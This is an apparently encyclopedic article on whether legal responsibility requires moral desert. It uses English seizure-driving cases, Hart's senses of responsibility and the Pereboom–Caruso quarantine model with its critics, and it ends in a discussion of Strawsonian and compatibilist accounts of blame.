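# Legal responsibility without moral desert in the governance of dangerous agents

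## What the law and morality each mean by responsibility

A state can restrain people, make them pay, or withdraw their permission to do something without claiming that they deserve to suffer. Health authorities isolate carriers of infectious disease, courts commit some psychiatric patients to hospital, and regulators ground aircraft with faulty parts. Legal responsibility without moral desert is the general form of this practice, in which an agent answers to the law or submits to its restrictions without anyone claiming that the agent deserves to suffer.

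Criminal courts mostly convict people for what they knowingly did, and many lawyers and philosophers think a just punishment is one the offender deserves. A minority of philosophers, the free will skeptics, hold that no one controls their actions in the way needed to deserve punishment, and some of them would run criminal justice more like public health. The question of whether responsibility requires desert also arises for artificial agents, which can do harm although few people think they deserve anything.

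"Responsible" can describe several relations between a person and a harm, and much of the dispute depends on which one a speaker means. A traffic accident shows how they differ.

### One accident, five questions

Suppose a woman driving through an English town has the first seizure of her life. She loses consciousness, and her car mounts the pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg. She then loses her licence.

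The driver caused the injury in the sense that her car hit the pedestrian, though one could also say that the seizure caused it. Neither statement settles whether she was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives a parallel case, in which someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but whether he is to blame remains open.

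It is harder to say who must compensate the pedestrian, whose usual claim would be in negligence, the civil wrong of failing to take reasonable care. In *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), a motorist had a stroke at the wheel without knowing it. The judge followed criminal cases on automatism, the defence that a person's body moved without the person's control. A driver escapes liability if his actions were "wholly beyond his control", most obviously because he suddenly lost consciousness. A driver who kept some control, however imperfect, and drove below the required standard must still pay.

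In *Mansfield and Another v Weetabix Limited and Another* (1997), the Court of Appeal doubted that decision and was more lenient to drivers. A lorry driver had a tumour, unknown to him, that starved his brain of glucose, and he missed a bend and crashed into a shop. The court found no negligence because he was unaware of his disability, even though it had come on gradually. Lord Justice Leggatt reasoned that a standard of care that ignored the driver's condition would impose strict liability, which does not depend on proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness. So the woman with the first seizure is not liable in negligence, and the pedestrian bears the loss unless compensation is available elsewhere.

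Someone whom hardly anyone would blame may still have to pay damages. In 2015 the Court of Appeal considered a claim against the estate of Vince, a man with a mental disorder whose actions had injured the claimant. According to *Dunnage v (1) Randall (2) UK Insurance Limited*, a case note from the barristers' chambers 12KBW, the judges found no principle that excuses a defendant from liability in negligence because a medical problem made him fall short of the normal standard of care. The claimant had argued that a mind, even if a deranged one, governed Vince's actions, and the court essentially agreed. The unconscious driver escapes liability because no mind was governing the car. As the UK Human Rights Blog's *How mad must you be, not to be responsible for your actions?* (2015) recounts, the judges also refused to let the criminal courts' answer decide the civil question.

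Her position would be weaker if she had felt ill beforehand. In *Green v Haynes*, Supperstone (2014) heard a High Court claim against a driver who had blacked out and hit a stationary queue of cars, leaving one man with permanent brain damage. Both sides accepted that the driver had passed out seconds before the collision. They disagreed about the minutes before that, when he had left a conference feeling unwell, telephoned his wife about a doctor's appointment, and set off for home. The claimant argued that he had been negligent in choosing to drive when he did, and in how he drove before he fainted.

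P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) explains why the woman is not to blame. Strawson thought that people resent the ill will or indifference that others show them. The woman showed neither, because she could not have foreseen the injury, so she has an excuse. She is still a responsible adult, and others can still expect due regard from her. Strawson contrasted such cases with those of young children and the severely ill, from whom nobody can reasonably demand better conduct. Philosophers now call these latter cases exemptions.

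Whether the driver in the Wimbledon school crash should be punished depends heavily on what the evidence shows about her past. In July 2023 her car crashed into an end-of-term party at a primary school in south London, and two eight-year-old girls died. Prosecutors decided in June 2024 not to charge her. According to their statement, reproduced in McShane's *4x4 driver charged over deaths of schoolgirls killed in crash at school*, she had had an epileptic seizure, no evidence pointed to an earlier one, and nothing suggested she could have predicted or prevented the crash. The police later reopened the investigation. In May 2026 prosecutors cited new evidence, whose nature was unclear, and charged her with causing death and serious injury by dangerous driving, according to the Associated Press' *Woman who drove into a tea party outside a London school charged* (2026). Her lawyers said she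 would plead not guilty, and they stand by the diagnosis of a seizure.

The licensing authority does not wait for any of this. Under the British government's guidance *Epilepsy and driving*, the woman in the example must stop driving at once and tell the DVLA, the agency that licenses drivers, which takes her licence away. She can reapply after six months without a seizure if the agency's medical advisers see no high risk of another, and otherwise after a year. If she had held a bus or lorry licence, she would have needed five years free of both seizures and epilepsy medication, even though the seizure would have been the same and she would have been just as innocent. Without considering fault, DVLA's *Assessing fitness to drive* (2025) sets the relevant risk of a sudden disabling event at 20% a year for cars and motorcycles and 2% a year for large lorries and buses, because lorries and buses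 are heavier and their drivers spend longer at the wheel.

A man who has had several waking seizures and told nobody injures a pedestrian during the next one. He has no more control at the moment of impact than the woman had. Yet he would very likely have to pay compensation, and most people would blame him. Prosecutors would also have a case, since under the guidance drivers can be fined up to £1,000 for not telling the DVLA and may be prosecuted after an accident. He loses his licence on medical grounds, as she does, and must go a full year without a seizure before he reapplies. Her wait might be shorter because she has had fewer seizures, but his silence does not lengthen his medical ban.

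### Hart's sea captain

In an essay of the 1960s, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish the senses of "responsibility". As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone on board. He drank every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He was rumoured to be mad, but doctors thought him responsible for his actions. He held the winter storms responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the lives and property lost, and he is still morally responsible for the deaths. In the opening chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, Karin Boxer assigns each use in the story to one of Hart's four senses.

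Role-responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Hart used "position" loosely, so if two friends on a climbing trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role-responsibility. A soldier ordered to pick up one piece of litter does not, because role-responsibilities call for care over a stretch of time. Drivers have such duties to other people on the road, including the duty to stop and to notify after a seizure. Boxer would extend the idea to the duty every normal adult has to keep her conduct within moral bounds.

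Causal responsibility doesn't require a person, which is why the captain could cite the storms. Hart noticed that tense often shows which kind of responsibility is meant. Saying that a living man *was* responsible for a shipwreck means that he caused it, while saying that he *is* responsible concerns what he is now liable to face for it.

The doctors certified capacity-responsibility, which is the ability to understand what one is doing and to direct one's behaviour accordingly. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces this pairing of understanding and self-control from Aristotle to Hart and beyond. Many philosophers now use a closely related concept, reasons-responsiveness, which is the ability to recognise reasons, including moral and legal ones, and to act on them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a person under hypnosis as someone who would behave the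 same way whatever reasons there were, and that description fits the woman during her seizure exactly. She could not have braked even for a child in the road. She regained the capacity a few minutes later.

Liability-responsibility is the sense that matters most to lawyers. In its moral form, it means being open to blame. In its legal form, broadly understood, it means being open to a sanction, a payment or a restriction. The captain faced punishment in a criminal court and payment in a civil one. The woman is liable only to a restriction, which the licensing agency can impose. Her case also shows that the four senses are only loosely connected, because she caused the harm and had a driver's duties throughout, but lacked capacity when she caused it.

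### Being answerable and being accountable

The philosopher Gary Watson argued in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) that people make two judgments when they call someone morally responsible for an act. According to Levy's summary in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an act is attributable to a person if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, and she is accountable if others can fairly impose sanctions on her for it.

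Watson was replying to Susan Wolf, who thought attribution was a superficial way to appraise someone. Wolf argued that a man raised in cruelty may act on values that are truly his, yet one can still doubt that he is responsible for having them. Watson denied that attribution is superficial, since what a person does can show what he fundamentally cares about. But he agreed that accountability requires more than attribution. Holding someone accountable means making demands on him and treating him worse when he fails to meet them, which raises a question of fairness that merely describing him does not. If his circumstances made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for a standard, it may be unfair to hold him fully accountable for breaching it.

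The woman's seizure is not attributable to her in Watson's sense, so the question of holding her accountable does not arise. The man's decision to keep quiet and keep driving is attributable to him because it shows how he weighed his own convenience against other people's safety. Nothing in the story makes it unfair to hold him accountable, unless the skeptics are right that it is unfair to hold anyone accountable.

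Each driver may have to answer for what happened before being held accountable. *Holding others responsible* starts from Watson's observation that a person is responsible *to* others *for* something. Antony Duff's chapter *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* builds on Watson to separate answerability from liability, in both morals and law. To be answerable is to owe other people an explanation, and a good enough explanation can defeat liability. The woman owes the pedestrian an account of how the car came to be on the pavement, and the account she has clears her. Duff adds two conditions. Those who call a person to answer must consider whether she is capable of answering now, as well as what she was capable of at the time, and they must be ready to listen.

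Some philosophers reject Watson's division and think a single concept of moral responsibility underlies both judgments. They can still grant that describing a man's values differs from imposing a sanction on him.

### Basic desert and its alternative

Free will skeptics argue against responsibility in a precise sense, which Derk Pereboom defines in terms of basic desert. Caruso adopts this definition in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*. A person is responsible for an act in this sense if it was hers in such a way that she would deserve blame if she understood that it was wrong, and praise if she understood that it was exemplary. The desert is basic because she deserves the blame or praise just for having done the act with that understanding. It does not depend on any good the response would do, or on rules that people would agree to live under.

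Gregg Caruso, who developed the skeptical view of punishment with Pereboom, tests for basic desert by imagining an all-knowing judge who deals with people after death, when no reward or penalty can deter, reform or protect anyone. Basic desert exists if it would still be right for this judge to treat the man who hid his seizures worse than the woman who had none to hide. Retributivists, who hold that punishment is justified because wrongdoers deserve it, think it would be right. Caruso thinks it would not, because he holds that people's actions ultimately result from factors beyond their control.

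The skeptics still allow people to hold the man responsible in a forward-looking sense, which means doing so in order to protect, reform, reconcile or deter, and not to repay a past wrong. Moritz Schlick gave an early and blunt version of this view in 1930, when he argued that the question of who is responsible is only the question of where a motive such as punishment can usefully be applied. R. Jay Wallace objected that this misses the nature of blame, which is a response to a particular person for something that person has done. A policy of producing good effects also has to consider anyone else whom the response might influence, and in exceptional cases it could recommend treating a person known to be innocent as blameworthy. Pereboom has narrower aims, which are to protect potential victims, repair relationships and help the wrongdoer become a better person. Someone can confront the man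 about his silence for all of those reasons. The confrontation is still about something he did, and it may well be painful for him, but causing him pain is not part of its purpose.

### Three separate questions

The question of legal responsibility without desert is really three questions, and the two drivers help with each.

Legal liability differs from moral desert, since the woman is liable to lose her licence but deserves no blame. Hardly anyone disputes this distinction. Hart's scheme already separated legal from moral liability, and Caruso grants that several kinds of responsibility survive even if basic desert does not.

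Taking away the woman's licence seems justified without any appeal to desert, but six months without a car is a modest loss, and nobody thinks she chose the danger she poses. Pereboom and Caruso want to go much further and detain dangerous offenders on the same ground that permits quarantine. Caruso lists Michael Corrado, John Lemos, Saul Smilansky and Victor Tadros among the critics he and Pereboom have had to answer. Much of the difficulty is that a carrier of disease differs from a man who knew the risk, could have acted on it, and did not.

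People also dispute whether courts and agencies can keep restriction separate from punishment in practice, even where the justification for restriction is sound. English law makes some effort to separate them for drivers. Doctors advise on the medical ban, it ends when the risk has fallen far enough, and the driver can appeal. But in England and Wales that appeal goes to a magistrates' court, according to the Epilepsy Society's *Driving regulations*, and criminal cases begin in magistrates' courts too. A criminal court can impose a driving ban as part of the sentence for the man who hid his seizures. He might then be banned for a year on medical grounds and for a year as a punishment, with no practical difference to him between the two.

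## The case for restraining dangerous people as carriers of disease are quarantined

Under Pereboom and Caruso's model, the state may detain dangerous offenders on the same grounds that it may quarantine carriers of disease, and this detention could last for life. Farina, Lavazza and Levin (2024), in *Pushing the Boundaries of the Quarantine Model*, call the model one of the most influential in criminal justice and raise objections that they hope will improve it.

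### Why no one would deserve punishment

Pereboom and Caruso accept that people's decisions cause their actions, but deny that anyone controls those decisions in the way that basic desert requires. Their argument does not rely on brain scans. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet found that electrical activity builds up in the brain about a third of a second before people become aware of intending to move, and some scientists concluded that conscious decisions do nothing. In *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, Pereboom and Caruso reply that the activity may only be an urge that comes before a decision.

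The main opponents of Pereboom and Caruso are compatibilists, who hold that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Compatibilists commonly say that a killer is responsible if he could recognise moral reasons, could regulate his conduct by them, and approved of his own decision. In *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model*, Caruso imagines a man, Plum, who meets all these conditions and has a medical implant in his brain. The implant normally has no effect on his reasoning, but one day it malfunctions and sets off a selfish train of thought that inevitably leads him to decide to kill someone. He had no control over the malfunction. Pereboom and Caruso see no relevant difference between Plum and an ordinary killer, whose genes and upbringing determined his reasoning just as surely. If Plum does not deserve to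 suffer for the killing, compatibilists must explain why the ordinary killer does.

In other versions of this argument, someone manipulates the killer on purpose, and Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias think this distinguishes those cases from ordinary killings. The manipulators would have brought about the killing across a wide range of circumstances, so their decision is the cause most firmly tied to it, whereas in ordinary life that cause is the killer's own deliberation. Caruso answers them with the implant case, in which nobody intends Plum to kill and a small change in circumstances would have broken the link between the malfunction and the murder. A compatibilist can still insist that Plum is responsible despite his odd history, and the argument has little force against anyone comfortable saying so.

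Libertarians about free will think that earlier causes do not determine free decisions. Suppose that the man who hid his seizures from the licensing agency feared losing his car but was also concerned for other people, and that these motives left open whether he would report his seizures. He kept quiet, but everything about him up to that moment was consistent with either decision, so nothing about him settled which one he made. Pereboom and Caruso call this the disappearing agent objection, and they conclude that he lacked the control that desert requires. Some libertarians answer that the man himself, rather than any event inside him, caused the decision. Pereboom and Caruso grant that this would give him enough control, but they cannot reconcile it with physics.

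Caruso also borrows an argument about luck from the philosopher Neil Levy, and thinks it would be enough by itself. People do not choose the genes, parents and surroundings that form their characters. An act that flows from someone's character reflects that luck, and any other act reflects luck in the circumstances around the time of acting. Compatibilists often reply that adults gradually take responsibility for their characters by working on them. Levy answers that this work is itself a series of acts, each of which depends on luck in one of the same two ways.

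Philosophers still dispute all of these arguments, but the skeptics may not need to prove that nobody deserves punishment. Pereboom (2021), in *Crime, Protection, and Compassion*, argues that harming someone requires a justification that meets a high standard of evidence, so it is seriously wrong to punish people on the ground that they deserve it if there is a substantial chance that nobody does. He also doubts that the state should be concerned with desert at all. Few people think the government should fund an institution to reward the morally exemplary, and Pereboom sees no better reason for it to fund deserved suffering.

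### The argument from quarantine

Caruso sets out the positive argument in four steps:

1. Criminals are not morally responsible for their crimes in the basic desert sense.
2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not responsible, in this or any other sense, for having caught them.
3. Most people agree that the state may sometimes quarantine these carriers, because people have a right to protect themselves and to prevent harm to others.
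4. For similar reasons, it could be as legitimate for the state to detain a dangerous criminal as to quarantine a carrier, even if the criminal does not deserve it.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. The first step only rules out a rival justification for detention, so people who believe in desert can accept the other three.

Pereboom and Caruso justify quarantine by the right to harm someone in defence of oneself or others. They prefer this to the utilitarian argument that quarantine does more good than harm overall, partly because many more people accept the right of self-defence than accept utilitarianism. The right also has clearer limits. If officials could prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man, a utilitarian would have to take the idea seriously, but self-defence gives no reason to confine him because he isn't threatening anybody. Under Caruso's rule, the state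 may limit a person's liberty only in accordance with the right of self-defence, only to the degree that this person's own threat warrants, and only by the least restrictive means that will protect the public. Whether the right permits harming someone who is not at fault for the danger is a separate dispute.

Skeptics could also justify punishment by its effects on the offender or on other people. According to moral education theories, punishment improves adults in the way parents hope it improves children. Pereboom and Caruso object that adult criminals usually already know their society's moral rules and are harder to change than children. They also object that deterrence as Jeremy Bentham conceived it, where the state punishes whenever doing so maximises happiness, could justify sentences that seem far too severe, could justify punishing the innocent, and uses some people merely as a means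 to the safety of others.

Pereboom has since moved some way towards accepting deterrence. His later chapter discusses Daniel Farrell's theory that people may threaten a would-be attacker with the minimum harm needed to stop him and may carry out the threat if he attacks. The state can issue and carry out such threats on everyone's behalf. This justification works best when the aim is to discourage the offender himself from attacking again. Harming him to discourage others is harder to justify, but Pereboom now thinks that a workable system probably needs some of this too, provided that the state never treats the offender merely as a means. *Deterrence and Self-Defence* objects that defensive harm is easiest to justify as a last resort, and governments usually have fairly harmless ways to keep people from turning to crime in the first place.

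### What the argument forbids

Because self-defence permits no more force than a threat requires, the state must use the least restrictive measure that gives adequate protection. Pereboom and Caruso call this the principle of least infringement. Restraint must also be proportionate to the danger, just as a mild infection does not justify quarantine. They would monitor a persistent shoplifter rather than detain him, even if nobody could reform him. They liken running a stop sign to having a common cold. A small fine is enough for a driver who runs a stop sign once, but a driver who does so repeatedly might face larger fines and eventually lose his licence.

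Applying these two limits to American prisons would free many people. Caruso cites a 2016 report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy institute, which estimated that 39% of prisoners in the United States, about 576,000 people, were held with little public safety rationale. Most of these were lower-level offenders, nearly all non-violent, who would do better with treatment, community service or probation. The rest had already served long sentences and posed little or no risk. How many would be freed depends on those estimates, but a state that could confine people only to prevent danger would have to justify many sentences again.

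Self-defence alone cannot explain why the state should treat the people it detains, since people who fight off an attacker do not normally owe him therapy afterwards. Pereboom and Caruso base the duty to rehabilitate on fairness. When the authorities isolate a woman with cholera, everyone else benefits from a hardship she does not deserve, and it would be unfair to leave her untreated to avoid a modest tax. If no one deserves detention either, society owes the offender a reasonable effort to make him safe for release. Critics ask whether it also owes him compensation.

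Some offenders will never be safe to release. The state may keep them confined, but it may not make their lives more miserable than protecting others requires. Pereboom and Caruso say this rules out the death penalty and confinement in most ordinary American prisons. Caruso adds that detained people should lose only their liberty, and should still be able to vote, study, get health care and telephone their families. These rights rest on respect for human dignity, so someone who accepted only the argument from self-defence would need a separate argument for them.

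### Preventing crime before anyone needs restraint

Health authorities resort to quarantine when other measures have failed to stop a disease from spreading. Caruso extends the comparison in what he calls the public health-quarantine model. Clean water and vaccination do more for public health than isolation wards, and he thinks a criminal justice system should likewise put most of its effort into improving the conditions that produce crime. He lists poverty, abuse, homelessness, addiction, mental illness and unequal education as examples, and argues that many of these conditions also make people ill.

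Caruso bases this programme on a theory of social justice, which holds that a just society makes sure everyone has enough of six things: health, reasoning, self-determination, attachment to others, personal security and respect. The theory is concerned with what people can do, which may differ from what they own. A bicycle does not help a woman get around if a disability prevents her from riding it or custom forbids women to ride. A government that wanted to reduce crime in Caruso's way would therefore have to look at what people in a poor district can do with their lives, as well as how much money they receive.

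Retributivists can also support better schools and mental health care, so the preventive programme does not by itself support the skeptics' position. The programme does change how one judges confinement, because every detention becomes evidence that earlier measures failed. But it gives a court little guidance on what to do with a man who has already attacked someone.

### From an assault to release

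Caruso discusses an experiment for which the psychologist Azim Shariff and his colleagues wrote a story about a man who beats another man to death. The man then undergoes two years of treatment that is almost 100% effective. The prosecution and defence agree that he will not reoffend and that detaining him longer would not deter anyone else. Caruso would release him. The steps in Caruso's reasoning show how much of the ordinary inquiry into fault would remain under the quarantine model.

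Caruso says that the state should not confine a competent adult until that person has caused a particular criminal offence, except perhaps in extraordinary circumstances. A court would therefore usually have to establish first that the defendant caused one. If it kept the law's current definitions, it would often also have to ask about the defendant's state of mind, because the law defines many serious offences partly by what the offender intended or knew.

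Officials then need to know whether the man can respond to reasons. If he has a severe mental illness and poses an immediate threat of serious harm, they might commit him to hospital, as the law already allows. If he is competent, they must estimate how dangerous he remains. Caruso mentions, without endorsing it, a widely used assessment called the HCR-20, in which a professional considers the man's history of violence, his recent mental state and insight, and the life he would return to, and rates his risk as low, moderate or high. Officials would also consider whether he planned the attack or lashed out in a panic, because this may help predict what he will do next, whereas a retributivist court would consider it to decide how much he deserves to suffer.

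If nothing milder would protect the public, the state confines a dangerous offender in decent conditions and begins treatment. Staff may ask him why he did it and whether he thinks it was right, and may urge him to apologise or change. These conversations are the closest Pereboom and Caruso come to blame. They serve the forward-looking aims that Pereboom and Caruso accept, and the two think they make sense only because he can respond to reasons.

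Caruso would require the state to prove at regular intervals that a detainee is still dangerous, for example with evidence of violence in prison or credible threats, and to release him if it cannot. He would also set a maximum term of about 20 years, with extensions only in exceptional cases. His model is Norway, where Anders Breivik received 21 years for killing 77 people in 2011. The state can keep extending Breivik's detention by five years at a time while he remains a threat, so he could still be held for the rest of his life. Caruso replies that a life sentence with parole has the same effect, because a parole board can always refuse release.

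Basic desert plays no part in any of these decisions, and most people would disagree with Caruso about that. Shariff and his colleagues asked their participants how long the man should spend in prison after his two years of treatment. Participants recommended about ten years if they had read a neutral passage, and about five if they had first read an attack on free will by the biologist Francis Crick. Caruso rightly takes this as evidence that belief in free will makes people more punitive. But even the participants who read Crick recommended, on average, years in prison for a man the story described as harmless, which suggests that reading arguments against free will would not be enough to make most people accept Caruso's answer.

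### Corrado's objection and his alternative

The legal scholar Michael Corrado agrees with Pereboom and Caruso that nobody deserves punishment. His main objection is that they treat every dangerous person as if they were ill, whether or not the person could have obeyed the law. He argues that carriers of disease are a poor comparison because the state does not quarantine them all. It leaves people with HIV free because they can avoid infecting others and the threat of punishment gives them a reason to.

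Caruso answers that people with HIV should stay free because their own precautions are a less restrictive measure. Someone who refuses to take precautions can lose that freedom, and Caruso gives the example of Typhoid Mary, a cook who carried typhoid and would not wash her hands or give up cooking. So he agrees that self-control affects how much risk someone poses, which preventive measures will work, and what kind of treatment might help, and denies only that it makes anyone deserve to suffer.

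The legal scholar Chloë Kennedy suspects that Caruso denies people control in the first half of his book and then reintroduces it in the second. She asks why someone with enough control to take part in therapy and answer for his conduct doesn't have enough to deserve blame. Caruso replies that people differ greatly in how well they respond to reasons, but that even the most reasonable person did not ultimately choose which reasons would move him. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already accept the arguments from manipulation and luck.

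Corrado would replace both punishment and quarantine with what he calls correction. Competent offenders would serve fixed terms, generally much shorter than American ones, in deliberately harsh conditions. Corrado thinks nobody deserves this harshness, but he considers it essential to correction, as blows are to boxing. A surgeon, by contrast, would gladly cure patients without cutting them. Correction teaches the offender that he will suffer again if he breaks the law again, and then leaves him to decide how to live. Corrado prefers this to detention that ends only when a psychologist approves of the offender. He would also pay offenders for the liberty they lose, as governments pay owners whose land they take for public use.

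Pereboom and Caruso deny that they would treat offenders as patients. In *A Clockwork Orange*, doctors give a violent young man a drug that makes him sick while he watches violent films, until violence alone sickens him. They change him without giving him any reason to change. Pereboom and Caruso would begin with methods that give offenders reasons to change, and they cite a programme that Vermont set up for violent prisoners in 1988. Groups met three to five times a week. At each session, one man described something he had done and what he had thought and felt before, during and after it. The others helped him find the distortions in his thinking, such as a car thief's belief that stealing cars is not so bad because it isn't robbing people.

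Of the 28 men who took part in the treatment programme, half later faced a new criminal charge, compared with 71% of the 96 men who did not take part. Within a year of release, 25% of participants and 46% of non-participants had been charged. The difference was statistically significant, but the treated group was small, and the men who took part may already have been more willing to change. The result supports the modest claim that treatment can appeal to an offender's reasons and still reduce crime. It cannot show that treatment would work for the most dangerous offenders, who matter most to the dispute over indefinite detention.

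When talking fails, Pereboom and Caruso would allow treatments that restore the ability to respond to reasons, such as antidepressants for a man with uncontrollable rages. They want the offender to consent and participate as actively as possible, and they would try less invasive methods first. For something as drastic as implanting electrodes in the brain, they are inclined to let him decide. But a man who faces confinement for life if he refuses has little choice, and Corrado's fixed terms would at least spare him that decision.

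Corrado thinks that rational, informed people would rather live under correction than under quarantine. He points out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had laws that let officials detain people as dangerous. He says that a state should have to convict a competent person of a defined crime, or show that he clearly intends harm, before detaining him, and should have to release him on a fixed date. Lemos (2024), in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections*, doubts that people would prefer correction, since few expect to be detained. Those detained by mistake could expect comfortable conditions and an early release under quarantine, while under correction they would serve a harsh term to the end. Officials can abuse either system, and Lemos suggests that health professionals independent of the state could decide whom to release from quarantine.

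He also thinks that quarantine would protect the public better, partly because the state could detain some dangerous people before they commit a crime. This matters little if Caruso would forbid such detention in practically all real cases. The stronger reason is that under Corrado's scheme an offender is released when his term ends, even if everyone expects him to attack again, whereas Pereboom and Caruso would keep him detained. Someone choosing between the schemes has to weigh that danger against the risk that officials will hold harmless people too long, and Corrado has not shown that every rational person would weigh them as he does.

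Lemos shares Corrado's fears about quarantine but thinks correction is no better justified, so he suggests that society should go on treating people as though they can deserve punishment. Society could then say that it is unjust to confine a competent person who has done nothing, or to hold someone for decades over a minor assault. Lemos concedes that there is not enough scientific or metaphysical evidence for the free will this requires. By Pereboom's standard, that should rule out his proposal, because nobody may inflict serious harm on so uncertain a basis. Lemos tries to limit the harm by making desert necessary but not sufficient for punishment. The state would also have to show that punishing the offender serves some further purpose, such as reforming him or deterring crime.

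## The compatibilist case for blame that serves the future

Lemos would have society treat people as though they can deserve punishment, while admitting that nobody has shown that they do. Some compatibilists see no need for this pretense, because they regard blame as a practice that people have built up, with rules about whom to blame and for what. On their view, someone who knowingly does something blameworthy under those rules, and with ordinary self-control, deserves the blame he gets. Whether to keep the practice is a separate question, which depends on how well it serves the people who live with it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this position for decades, and in *Just Deserts* (2021) he and Caruso debate whether what it preserves is really desert.

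### Strawson's two attitudes

Suppose a stranger knocks a man over in the street. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Strawson, the man will probably stop resenting this, and may even feel grateful, if he learns that the stranger was rushing to help him. If the stranger was barging past to reach somebody else, the man may resent it a little less, but some resentment will probably remain.

Strawson called such feelings reactive attitudes, because they respond to the good or ill will that people show. Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* lists among them resentment, gratitude, feelings of betrayal, indignation, which people feel on behalf of others, and guilt, which they feel about themselves. Someone open to these feelings takes the participant attitude, dealing with the other person as a party to a relationship who can make demands and has to meet demands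 in turn.

To take the objective attitude toward someone is to see him as a person to manage, cure, train or simply avoid. A nurse who takes this attitude toward a delirious patient may still pity or fear him, but she does not resent what he shouts at her. According to the Open University's commentary on the essay, some dealings become impossible without the reactive attitudes. Strawson's examples are quarrelling and reasoning with someone, though one can still fight him or talk to him.

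People sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults too, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of a relationship. In "Freedom and Resentment", Strawson denied that this could be their normal stance. People exempt small children and delirious patients because of a particular incapacity, and determinism does not imply that everybody has such an incapacity. Strawson argued that people are psychologically unable to give up the reactive attitudes altogether, and that determinism would not rationally require them to. If they could choose whether to do so, he added, they would have to weigh what human life would gain and lose.

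In Lake's symposium *The Stubborn System of Moral Responsibility*, Caruso objects that Strawson takes for granted the practice that needs justifying. Caruso follows the philosopher Bruce Waller, who rejects moral responsibility but keeps a modest kind of free will. Waller rejects the rule that competent adults are responsible. He does not excuse everyone as deranged, so pointing out that most adults are competent does not answer him.

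Caruso also has a good reply about what is psychologically possible. If someone seriously wronged his wife and daughter, he doubts he could avoid some resentment. But a legislator who sets sentences has time to reflect, and can refuse to count resentment as a reason for a sentence. Strawson's claim is much more convincing about marriages and friendships than about sentencing.

In Tufts Now's *Do We Deserve Our Punishments—and Our Rewards?* (2021), Caruso suggests replacing blame with disappointment, even with children. He would also have parents ask a child why he made the choices he did, as a teacher does when discussing a student's painting. Nobody asks that of someone they are merely managing, so Caruso doesn't seem to want parents to manage their children like patients, even though Hieronymi classes disappointment as an objective attitude. It seems possible to give up resentment and still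 reason with people, but Strawson's contrast between objective and participant attitudes makes this harder to see.

Philosophers disagree about whether Strawson thought the participant attitude must be justified by its effects. On the usual reading, he thought the practice as a whole neither needs nor allows outside justification. McGeer (2014) reads him as an avowed consequentialist, someone who judges practices by their results. If McGeer is right, Strawson was closer to Dennett than most of his admirers suppose.

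### Who can respond to reasons

Strawson said little about what a person must be able to do before others can fairly resent him. Fischer and Ravizza addressed this in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), arguing that someone is responsible for an act if it came from a process, such as deliberation or habit, that is his own and moderately responsive to reasons. The process becomes his own as he grows up and comes to see himself as a fair target for other people's reactions to what he does.

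For moderate responsiveness, Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. They test for it by imagining the same process operating in other circumstances. The person must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. For acting on reasons, it is enough that in at least one of those circumstances he would have a sufficient reason to do otherwise and would do otherwise because of it.

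An accountant who embezzles from his employer normally passes Fischer and Ravizza's test. He knows the theft harms someone, he treats a higher risk of discovery as a stronger reason to stop, and he would have left the money alone if an auditor had been standing behind him. It doesn't matter whether earlier causes determined him to steal, because the test concerns what he would do in other circumstances. Now suppose a man with advanced dementia pockets goods in a shop in front of the guard, whatever the goods cost and whoever tells him to stop. He fails the test, and Fischer and Ravizza would not hold him responsible.

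Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for acting on reasons causes trouble in intermediate cases. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a man so afraid of going outdoors that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, although he would run out if his house were on fire. Because he would react to a fire, Fischer and Ravizza have to say that he could have reacted to the wedding. They accept this because they think a process that can react to one reason can react to any. Most people would find it harsh to blame him, and a test based on how hard it was for him to leave would fit that judgment better.

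Dennett's standard is less formal. He thinks people have the self-control that desert requires if they can generally be moved by reasons and adjust their behaviour accordingly. Skeptics say that a person cannot control his past. Dennett replies that the past does not control him either, because control would require monitoring what he does and adjusting interventions in response, which the past cannot do. Caruso grants that self-control matters, as he does in his reply to Kennedy, but thinks that no amount of it is enough for basic desert.

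### Looking back within a practice that looks ahead

In 1961 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended a simple account of why self-control matters. Threats may work on a schoolboy who neglects his homework because he is lazy, but they are useless on one who cannot understand the material. So the teacher has a reason to hold the lazy boy responsible but not the other. Schlick had said much the same thirty years earlier. This account ties each act of blame too closely to its results. People blame dead tyrants, whom nobody can influence, and they train dogs without thinking that dogs are to blame for anything.

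Later compatibilists avoid these problems by considering effects only at the level of the whole practice. John Rawls had described such a division in 1955, in which a judge sends a man to prison because he committed a robbery, while a legislator keeps laws against robbery because they make people safer. In his foreword to *Just Deserts*, Pereboom uses a similar example, in which judges consider only what offenders have done, not the safety that justifies the system. It would make sense for these judges to think of the penalties as deserved, but the desert would not be basic, because it would depend on the good that the system does.

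Dennett illustrates the backward look with a broken promise. A man arranges his week around a promise another man made him on Monday, and on Friday he discovers that the other man has broken it without an excuse. He blames the promise-breaker for what he did, without first calculating whether blame will improve him. The forward look concerns why people should have promises at all. Dennett thinks that everyone depends on being able to count on others, and that promising would collapse if nobody could hold anyone to a promise.

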